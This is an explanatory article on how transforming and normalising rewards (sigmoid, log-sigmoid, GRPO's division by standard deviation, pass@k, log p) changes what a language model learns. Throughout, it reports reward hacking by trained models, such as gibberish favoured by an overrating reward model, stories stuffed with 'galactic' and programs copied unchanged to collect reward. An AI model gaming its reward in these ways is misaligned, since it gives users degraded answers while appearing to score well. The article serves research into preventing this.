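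Suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% of the time, and gibberish 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 3 and 8, so it badly overrates gibberish. The table gives the best policy for each of several rewards.

| Reward | α | Ordinary | Good | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 2 | 64.1% | 32.0% | 3.9% |
| r | 1 | 15.3% | 34.1% | 50.6% |
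| 2r | 1 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| √r | 1 | 60.7% | 38.2% | 1.1% |

Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving α, so the third row is also the best policy for r at α = 0.5. No change in α can reproduce the effect of the square root, which shrinks the gap between ordinary and good from 3 to 1.73 but the gap between good and gibberish from 5 to 1.10. The ratio of two answers' probabilities depends on the gap between their scores, so a transformation that changes the gaps unevenly changes the best policy.

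### Why designers centre the scores

Without a nonlinear transformation, adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the best policy, because the normalizing constant Z cancels it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this no longer holds when a nonlinear transformation is applied after the constant is added.

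A reward model might score two answers to one prompt 0 and 2, and two answers to another prompt 10 and 12. Both gaps are 2, so the model predicts the same 88% preference for the higher-scoring answer. If the designer replaces each score r with log σ(r), the gap becomes 0.57 on the first prompt and 0.00004 on the second. Training would then do almost nothing to improve answers to the second prompt, because of a 10-point offset that the preference data never determined.

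The remedy is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt before applying the transformation. This removes any constant added to all of that prompt's scores.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues derived their curve from a goal for the training. They suppose that every answer is either good or not, and that the trained model should answer as the starting model would if it gave only good answers. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should then be proportional to π₀(y) × P(good | y). To let the designer vary the strength of the training, they raise the second factor to a power:

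π₀(y) × P(good | y)^(1/α)

For any reward u, the KL-penalised optimum is proportional to π₀(y) exp(u(y)/α). The two expressions match if u(y) = log P(good | y).

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference answer. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that, so the reward becomes

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

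The transformed reward is nearly a straight line with a slope of 1 far below the reference. Above the reference, it levels off toward zero, so improving an already good answer adds little reward.

Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores are 4.60 and 6.91 above the reference. At α = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better answer relative to the other by exp(6.91 − 4.60), or about 10. With the transform, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A reward model trained on noisy comparisons probably can't distinguish two such answers, so a factor of 10 would mostly amplify its errors.

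The transform also helps when a designer wants several properties at once. For example, if answer X beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and answer Y does so 45% and 99% of the time, the raw scores add up to 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 for X and −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 for Y, so training on the sum doesn't favour either. The transformed scores add up to log(0.9 × 0.9) = log 0.81 for X and log(0.45 × 0.99) = log 0.446 for Y, which favours X because its product is 1.8 times as large. If the judgements of a given answer on the two properties are independent, each product is the probability that the answer beats the reference on both, so the sum of transformed scores works as a logical AND.

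To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference score was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on the prompt. They trained with many values of α, then compared models that had moved equally far from the starting model.

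Training on the transformed reward produced better answers at every distance, as measured by both a larger reward model and a prompted version of PaLM 2. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller one's errors, but PaLM 2 gives a more independent check. The trained models produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, both of which the reward model overvalued.

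Centring alone made no difference, as the formula for the optimum predicts, and the log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw reward. When the researchers trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, the sum of transformed scores beat the best weighted sum of raw scores. This held even when the trained model stayed close to the starting model, where there was little reward hacking to prevent, so that part of the gain probably comes from the sum acting as a logical AND.

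### Using the preference itself as the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses the reward σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference answers from the starting model. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would prefer the new answer to a reference answer.

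| Score relative to the reference | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | −5.01 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.007 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.993 |

Fu and colleagues propose giving the reward an upper and a lower bound, because very large rewards are hard for PPO's critic network to predict. They also propose that the reward rise quickly at first and then level off, since high scores are less trustworthy than low ones. The sigmoid of a centred score is steepest at zero, where training starts.

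They also prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)² if the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1. They used a γ of 0.999, which makes this bound a million, too loose to tell us much about real training. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, which is a simpler and more informative bound.

Their main test used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They fine-tuned it on preferred answers to get a starting model, then trained that model with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are corrected for such judges' tendency to favour long answers.

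| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Running mean subtracted, divided by standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid, centred on reference answers | 70.8% | 1,207 |

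Training on the raw score ruined the model, leaving it with a win rate of 0.1%. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, one such model produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic-sounding words.

Clipping probably failed because its limits rose with the average score, so the model could always get more reward by raising its scores further.

Min-max rescaling only shifts the scores and divides them by their range, so its result complicates the case for a curve. If the scores span 20 points, the division has the same effect on the best policy as raising α from 0.005, the weight in this test, to 0.1. Fu and colleagues found separately that raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced reward hacking, so much of the sigmoid's advantage over the raw score may come from smaller rewards rather than the shape of the curve. The shape seems to matter more in longer training, because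 the win rate during a second pass through the data fell with min-max rescaling but held steady with the sigmoid.

A different experiment supports the second design principle more directly. A model trained with a sigmoid shifted to the right, nearly flat at the starting point and steep later, learned slowly at first and then began reward hacking. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to raise the best win rate reached during training. It mainly keeps the win rate high for longer, so exactly when developers stop training matters less.

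### Why the log-sigmoid did worse in the later test

Given Wang and colleagues' results, 47.6% is surprisingly low, and Fu and colleagues don't explain it. The shape of the curves near the top can't be the reason, because the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid both rise by about 0.009 between a preference of 99% and one of 99.9%.

The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid use different reference points, however. Suppose the 85th percentile is 2 points above a typical reference answer. At 4 points above the typical answer, the log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.12 and the sigmoid a slope of 0.018, so the log-sigmoid pushes scores up almost seven times as hard in a range where they may already be unreliable. At the typical answer itself, the slopes are 0.88 and 0.25, so the same α restrains the log-sigmoid less.

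The log-sigmoid also has no lower bound, so the critic has to predict a wider range of rewards. An answer 10 points below the reference gets a reward of about −10, compared with almost zero under the sigmoid.

Wang and colleagues varied α and matched models by their distance from the starting model, while Fu and colleagues used one small α and compared models after a fixed amount of training. A log-sigmoid with a larger α or a lower reference might have done better in Fu and colleagues' test.

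### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared the sigmoid with the raw score on four base models, using a different set of preference data. Under PPO, training on the raw score led to reward hacking in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, and the sigmoid prevented a collapse in all three. On Qwen3-4B, neither reward caused a collapse and the sigmoid had no clear advantage. In a small check of the automated judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers themselves. One preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

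The sigmoid's advantage over the raw score shrank under GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. On Llama, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and to 62% with the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better, with a win rate of 84% compared with 81% for the sigmoid.

Fu and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO has no critic for large rewards to destabilise. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which can undo the sigmoid's flattening. If a group has two answers that score 4 and 5 above the reference, the sigmoid turns those scores into 0.982 and 0.993. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the spread, the original scores and the sigmoid values both become −1 and 1.

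If an algorithm subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the spread, a transformation that is too flat can stop learning altogether. In *SHIFT* (2026), a study of video-generating models, the reward models gave large positive or negative scores, and a sigmoid pushed them all close to 0 or 1. The differences within each group nearly vanished, so training stalled. The researchers hadn't centred the scores first, so many would have fallen on the flat parts of the sigmoid. They went back to the raw scores and clipped the differences from the group average instead.

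Developers with ordinary preference data may not need to transform the reward. Fu and colleagues also tested DPO, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. On Llama, DPO reached a win rate of about 74%, well above either version of GRPO.

### A curve can't correct the ranking

In the earlier example, the reward model ranks gibberish above a good answer. A strictly increasing curve can't correct that ranking, but it can change how much the mistake affects the best policy. With the ordinary answer as the reference, the sigmoid gives the following best policies.

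| Reward | α | Ordinary | Good | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(r) | 1 | 85.0% | 14.9% | 0.2% |
| σ(r) | 0.1 | 8.7% | 89.8% | 1.4% |
| σ(r) | 0.01 | Almost zero | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| σ(r) | 0.005 | Almost zero | 0.8% | 99.2% |

At α = 0.1, the sigmoid works very well, whereas with the raw score the good answer's share never exceeds 43% at any α. But as α falls, even a tiny lead in reward decides which answer the model gives, and at α = 0.005 it almost always gives the gibberish, even with the sigmoid. Since Fu and colleagues used that value, their good results probably depend on training ending long before the model reached the best policy for its reward. The sigmoid slows the drift towards wrongly scored answers, which gives developers more time to stop training.

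The sigmoid also levels off rather late. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preferences matched the judged win rates up to about 80% and became less reliable above that. At 80%, the sigmoid's slope is still 0.16, compared with 0.25 at its steepest.

In best-of-n sampling, the developer leaves the model alone, samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Applying an increasing curve to the scores doesn't change which answer is kept, because it doesn't change their order. With 1,000 samples, the starting model in the example produces gibberish at least once 63% of the time, and best-of-n then picks it whatever increasing curve the designer applies. When several scores are added together, however, transforming each one first can change how the answers rank. This is why Wang and colleagues' logical AND improved best-of-n sampling too.

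In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) describe best-of-n as the limit, as α approaches zero, of choosing among samples with weights of exp(r/α), where r is a sample's score. They argue that the safest rule depends on how the scores are distributed. If few samples score close to the maximum, picking the top one is a reasonable risk. If many do, the top score is more likely to reflect an error, and weights proportional to the score are safer. With proportional weights, a sample scoring 0.9 gets 1.5 times the weight of one scoring 0.6, while exponential weights with α = 0.1 give it about 20 times the weight. Their method estimates the distribution for each prompt and adjusts the weights accordingly.

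### When a few scores are enormous

The KL penalty can fail completely if the starting model has a small chance of producing answers with enormous scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed scores, where the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Z is then infinite for every α, so the formula for the best policy no longer works.

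Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and a policy raises the chance of scoring above 1,000 to 1%. This adds about 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.15. Raising the chance of scoring above a million to 0.001% also adds about 15, with a divergence of 0.0003. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average score while staying almost identical to the starting model, and its answers may be no better. If the starting model's chance were e⁻ᵗ instead, either change would require a divergence of about 10.

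Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty improves the true quality of answers when the reward model's errors have light tails and are unrelated to that quality. If true quality has no upper limit, the improvement has no limit either. They tested two open reward models, partly by searching for token sequences with extreme scores, and the scores looked light-tailed. But they doubt that the errors are unrelated to quality, because other researchers have found that optimising against such reward models eventually makes answers worse.

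Bounding each answer's score prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but bounding the average score doesn't. If the designer maximises σ(E[r]) minus a KL penalty, rare, enormous scores can still bring σ(E[r]) close to its maximum while the policy barely diverges from the starting model. The objective then favours staying as close as possible to that model over improving the answers.

Kwa and colleagues also warn that bounding a reward can make it a poor match for the actual goal. If a trading program's reward can't fall below a fixed limit, a large loss and a ruinous one can get the same reward, so the program isn't trained to avoid the ruinous one any more than the other.

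Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, ran the opposite experiment and made the tails heavier. They raised the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of answers stayed the same, but under a KL penalty the quality of the answers, as measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. The collapse disappeared when they replaced the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in any answer's probability more heavily. Raising scores to a power also makes the larger ones bigger relative to the penalty, so heavier tails may not be the only cause of the collapse.

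### Changing the ranking instead

Some recent methods try to correct the training signal itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a second language model reads samples of the answers every five training steps and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. A third model then checks each new answer and subtracts 0.5 from its score for every listed habit it finds. An answer with a score of 2.3 and one bad habit drops to 1.8, below a clean answer with a score of 2.0. Applying an increasing function to the scores could not reverse their order in this way.

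The researchers tested the method on counselling replies and short stories. When training used the reward model alone, its scores kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties raised the benchmark score late in training from 3.39 to 3.84 for counselling and from 56.0 to 60.8 for stories. They also raised the best score reached during training, from 3.69 to 3.92 for counselling and from 58.9 to 62.1 for stories. When the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, reward hacking still occurred.

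Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how far the last layer of the reward model would have to change to move an answer to the other side of the average, and they give less weight to answers where a small change would be enough. If the designer allows for an error of 0.02, an answer keeps 96% of its influence when the required change is 0.5, and 60% when it is 0.05. The method had the highest win rate in most of their tests on summarising and following instructions, but it can't detect an error that the reward model makes by a wide margin, such as the score of 8 for gibberish.

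## What does normalising right-or-wrong rewards make a language model maximise?

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives examples of a maths problem with a known solution, code that must pass tests, and a rule about an answer's format. The reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't.

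Applying an increasing function to a right-or-wrong reward has little effect, because it only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers. But developers usually have the model attempt each prompt several times and then normalise the rewards within each group of attempts, which can change what the model learns to maximise.

### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

GRPO, the algorithm from the previous section that compares each answer with its group, gives each attempt the score

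(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in ten is correct, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the correct attempt scores 3 and each wrong one scores −0.33. If nine in ten are correct, each correct attempt scores 0.33 and the wrong one scores −3. Mroueh points out that GRPO mostly reinforces successes when they are rare and mostly penalises failures when those are rare. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

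### The objective behind the division

Davis and Recht (2025) worked out what several such schemes maximise in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Let p be the model's success rate on one prompt and π(y) the probability that it gives answer y. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise it fastest. For each attempt y, training moves the parameters along ∇log π(y), multiplied by the weight the algorithm gives that attempt.

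In the plainest scheme, the weight is the reward, so only correct attempts count. The average update is then

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇p

where the sums run over the correct answers. This scheme therefore raises p itself. Subtracting the average reward makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over all possible answers.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is close to √(p(1−p)) in a large group. Its average update is therefore approximately ∇p/√(p(1−p)). By the chain rule, this is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO approximately maximises 2 arcsin √p.

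Another scheme discards the wrong attempts and averages the updates from the correct ones. In a large group, this amounts to dividing by p, so the average update becomes ∇p/p, the gradient of log p.

Each scheme is thus a success-rate transform: it maximises the average, over all prompts, of some increasing function h(p) of the success rate p. The slope h′(p) is the weight given to a small improvement in p. The last row of the table shows a different goal, the chance that at least one of k = 8 attempts succeeds.

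| Scheme | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large group | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct attempts only, large group | log p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| At least one success in 8 | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | 7.5 | 0.06 | Almost zero |

Smaller groups give less extreme weights. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no success, in which case the prompt contributes nothing. Davis and Recht's formulas for finite groups give a weight in this case of about 3.7 for GRPO and 15 for training on correct attempts only. Adding attempts therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise.

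### When the choice of h matters

A model that answers every prompt correctly every time is best under all these objectives. Every h also ranks policies the same way if there is only one prompt. The choice of h matters when one model has to handle many prompts and can't always answer them all correctly, because h then determines which prompts the model does worse on in order to do better on others.

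Suppose a model can end up with success rates of 100% and 10% on two prompts (policy X) or 80% and 20% (policy Y).

| Average over the two prompts | Policy X | Policy Y | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.55 | 0.50 | X |
| 2 arcsin √p | 1.89 | 1.57 | X |
| log p | −1.15 | −0.92 | Y |
| At least one success in 8 | 0.78 | 0.92 | Y |

GRPO gives the same ranking as the plain average here because it puts a large weight on the last few percentage points before 100%. In other cases it gives the same ranking as the logarithm. For example, it ranks success rates of 60% and 25% above 90% and 1%, although the second pair has the higher average.

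Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to p, and expect the best choice to vary by task. If users get one answer per prompt and every prompt counts equally, the average of p is the share of prompts the model gets right. A designer needs a reason to pick another h, such as faster learning or a task that allows several attempts.

The division can also matter for a single prompt if training includes a KL penalty, because the penalty stops the model from reaching 100%. Mroueh analysed this case by assuming that each round of training finds the exact best policy for that round's scores. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the new odds of success are

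starting odds × exp( 1 / (α√(p(1−p))) )

where p is the success rate after the previous round. With a starting rate of 10% and α = 1, the success rate goes to 76%, then 53%, and settles at 45%. Without the division, it would settle at 23%. The standard deviation is never more than 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward relative to the penalty. Mroueh proved that the rate at which GRPO settles is always higher than the starting model's, provided the starting model succeeds at least occasionally.

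### Overconfidence when outcomes are random

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO on yes-or-no questions whose outcomes, unlike the answers discussed so far, depended on chance. The model had to state the probability of a yes, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the outcome that occurred. Stating the true probability gives the highest average reward.

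Dividing by the standard deviation removes that property. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half the attempts in a group state 70% and half state 90%. All are scored against the same outcome. If the outcome is yes, 90% earns 0.25 more than 70%. If it is no, 90% earns 1.10 less. On average, stating 90% is worse by 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15. But after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the better answer in the group always scores 1 and the other −1. The large loss after a no now counts the same as the small gain after a yes. Since yes is more common, training favours 90% over 70%, and by the same reasoning 99% over 90%.

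In the derivation of h(p), GRPO divides all the scores for a prompt by roughly the same number. That derivation doesn't cover this case, because the divisor here depends on which outcome occurred. The division therefore changes the best policy even for a single question and a model that could learn the true probability exactly.

Bereket and Leskovec first used a toy model with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of a yes. The model could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With GRPO, it learned to state 1% for every category whose true probability was below 50% and 99% for every category above. They then trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, on results from a laboratory experiment. It had to predict whether altering one gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells.

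The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. RLOO, one of the comparison methods, subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing, and PPO subtracts its critic's prediction, also without dividing.

| Algorithm | Error, toy data | Error, gene experiment | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
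| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Removing the division eliminated the overconfidence, which is strong evidence that the division caused it. Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

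### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as a way to set the step size. If p is the success rate on a prompt, the variance of the rewards, p(1−p), limits how sharply the gradient can change as the parameters change. When p is near 50%, a small update can change the gradient a lot, so large steps are risky. Near 0% or 100%, the gradient changes more slowly, so larger steps are safe. Dividing by the standard deviation shortens steps in the first case and lengthens them in the second.

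They proved that GRPO has a faster guaranteed rate of convergence than the plain gradient if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The proof assumes a simplified model, exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt, and no interference between prompts, meaning that learning one prompt doesn't affect the others. Without interference, the model doesn't have to sacrifice one prompt for another, so the choice of h hardly matters. The proof therefore supports dividing by the standard deviation as a way to learn faster, but doesn't cover what happens when prompts compete. In their measurements, the gradients for different prompts barely interacted at first but interacted more as training went on.

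Ge and colleagues tested the division on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO's training accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher than the plain gradient's on easy problems and about 7 points higher on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. GRPO also did better than a version that divided all the scores in a batch by the same number, so the gain didn't come only from larger updates. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the differences between these methods were too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

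They also proposed IS-GRPO, a variant that picks prompts with probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards. A prompt with half the standard deviation gets updates scaled up twice as much, but comes up half as often. The two effects cancel, so the average update again points in the direction that raises the plain average of p. IS-GRPO's convergence guarantee doesn't require that prompts not interfere with each other. In the 7-billion-parameter test, it kept a small lead over the plain gradient.

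### Aiming for one success in several attempts

If a program can also check answers after training, a developer may care less about the first attempt than about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a prompt with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. *RSPO* (2025) points out that a model with a 50% success rate has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row, so raising that rate can barely improve pass@10 on that prompt.

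GRPO can lower pass@k when k is large. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GRPO clearly raised the success rate for up to 16 attempts, but with many more attempts, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original model. In Mroueh's idealised analysis, GRPO multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor. He and colleagues found that in practice it mostly reinforced correct proofs that were already likely and almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones.

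To remedy this, they lowered the reward for a correct proof by up to 25%, depending on how likely the model was to write it compared with its other attempts. The untrained model solved 7,707 of 9,600 training problems with 32 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO increased that total by 153 during a single pass through the data, and the best version with the new reward increased it by 358. That version also used a stronger KL penalty and took two passes over each batch of attempts instead of one. Those two changes without the new reward increased the total by 301, so the reward accounts for only part of the improvement.

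A developer can also train on pass@k directly. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows how to estimate its gradient without bias from a group of attempts. For example, with k = 2 and one success in four attempts, the correct attempt gets a weight of 0.5. Each wrong attempt gets a third of that, about 0.17, because a random pair that includes it has a one-in-three chance of including the correct attempt.

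Training on pass@k can lower the success rate of a single attempt. Both measures rise together on any one prompt, but the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps on one can hurt on another. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 5% to 6% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 88%. The average success rate falls from 47.5% to 47%, while the average pass@8 rises from 67% to 70%, because at least one of eight attempts at the easy prompt still almost always succeeds.

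Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in five training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model (*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*). After 500 steps of training on pass@8, the average pass@8 on 500 unseen problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while the single-attempt success rate fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The directions that improved the two measures were nearly independent at the start of training but partly opposed each other by the end, which supports the explanation that prompts compete for shared parameters.

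### Keeping some weight on easy prompts

Training on pass@k puts almost no weight on prompts that the model usually solves. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, instead use exponential utility with a positive β, the risk-seeking kind, on each prompt. For rewards of 1 and 0, this gives

h(p) = (1/β) log(1 − p + p exp(β))

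At β = 2, the weight on a small improvement is 3.0 at p = 0.01, 0.76 at p = 0.5 and 0.44 at p = 0.99. Hard prompts count for more, but getting worse at easy ones still lowers the objective.

The table compares the methods by their average results on six sets of competition-level maths problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one of the paper's datasets. The middle row is the pass@k method that did best with 32 attempts.

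| Method | One attempt | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.6% | 45.3% |
| Best pass@k method | 26.2% | 51.0% |
| Exponential utility | 28.6% | 48.3% |

Across all their models, exponential utility raised the 32-attempt figure by about 4 points over GRPO and left the single-attempt figure about the same or up to 3 points higher. Of the prompts in five of the problem sets, 8% went from never solved under GRPO to solved up to 40% of the time, while 3% went the other way. Some easy prompts got worse, with 3% going from always solved to solved most of the time, while 1% improved from most of the time to always. The estimator from *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, tested only on a smaller model, did worse than GRPO on both measures. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its lack of negative scores, which they say made the model's answers lose variety quickly.

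The logarithm of p also keeps some weight on easy prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates it to pass@k through the series

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

The kth term in the series for log p contains (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that k attempts all fail. Maximising log p therefore raises pass@k for every k, with less weight on larger k. Averaging over the correct attempts in a group of N includes the first N terms of the series, so sampling more attempts brings the objective closer to log p. The method, MaxRL, changes one line of standard code to divide by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation.

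On randomly generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128. On a fixed set of school maths problems, MaxRL learned more slowly at first but overtook both GRPO and RLOO after about 30 passes through the data. Two Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL matched or beat models trained with GRPO on four maths benchmarks, and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to reach the same pass@k. That saving depends on having a perfect checker to pick out the correct answer.

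*RL2ML* (2026) puts these objectives on a continuous scale from p through log p to functions that favour hard prompts even more. According to the paper, getting closer to log p is not necessarily best when training is limited.

### From right-or-wrong to graded rewards

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithm to graded rewards. Any threshold turns a graded reward into a right-or-wrong one, by counting an attempt as right if its reward exceeds the threshold. The paper's method, TailRL, maximises the logarithm of the chance of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. In practice, the attempts that exceed a threshold share the credit for it equally. If three attempts earn 0, 0.2 and 0.6, the second and third share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2 and get 0.1 each. The third alone gets the remaining 0.4, for a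 total of 0.5, so it receives five times the second attempt's credit for three times the reward.

In one test, a small language model had to rewrite slow programs to run faster. A rewrite that gave wrong results earned a reward of 0, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original, so copying the program unchanged earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

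GRPO and RLOO both taught the model to copy. More than 98% of its programs were correct, but the average reward stayed just below 1. With TailRL, the model made more mistakes, but its average reward was 2.92. On unseen programs, TailRL's best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO. Each method had three training runs of the same length, and TailRL was still improving when they ended.

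TailRL therefore also did better on the average reward, which RLOO is meant to maximise. RLOO settled on copying, which wasn't the best policy under either objective, because copying was common and safe at the start, while faster programs were too rare to influence the updates much. In this test, the logarithm helped the model find a policy with a higher average reward.

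## How common are harmful reward changes, and how can they be caught?

Nobody has measured how often reward changes are harmful across the field. The closest evidence comes from reviews of published rewards and from experiments in which people or language models wrote rewards for tasks with a known goal.

### Rewards written by people

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. At least 13 used reward shaping, such as bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Staying centred and keeping to one lane usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

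Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the original reward or guaranteed that the shaping was harmless. A bonus without a guarantee can still be harmless, as the bonus of 3 for the door was, so these figures count papers where shaping could have done harm, whether or not it did.

Knox and colleagues found errors with a simple comparison. For nine of the published rewards, they compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of them. This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress. If a car gets 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash, crashing after 5 kilometres scores 2, while staying parked scores 0.

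Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 10, a trip with a crash halfway scores −30, and staying parked scores 0. A car that completes three trips for every crash averages zero, the same as a parked car, while crashing once every 35 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 before staying parked scored higher.

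One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Because the papers didn't separate shaping from the original reward, we can't tell which one caused the problem. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers in this field paid too little attention to reward design.

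All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at how it behaved, adjusted the reward and tried again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

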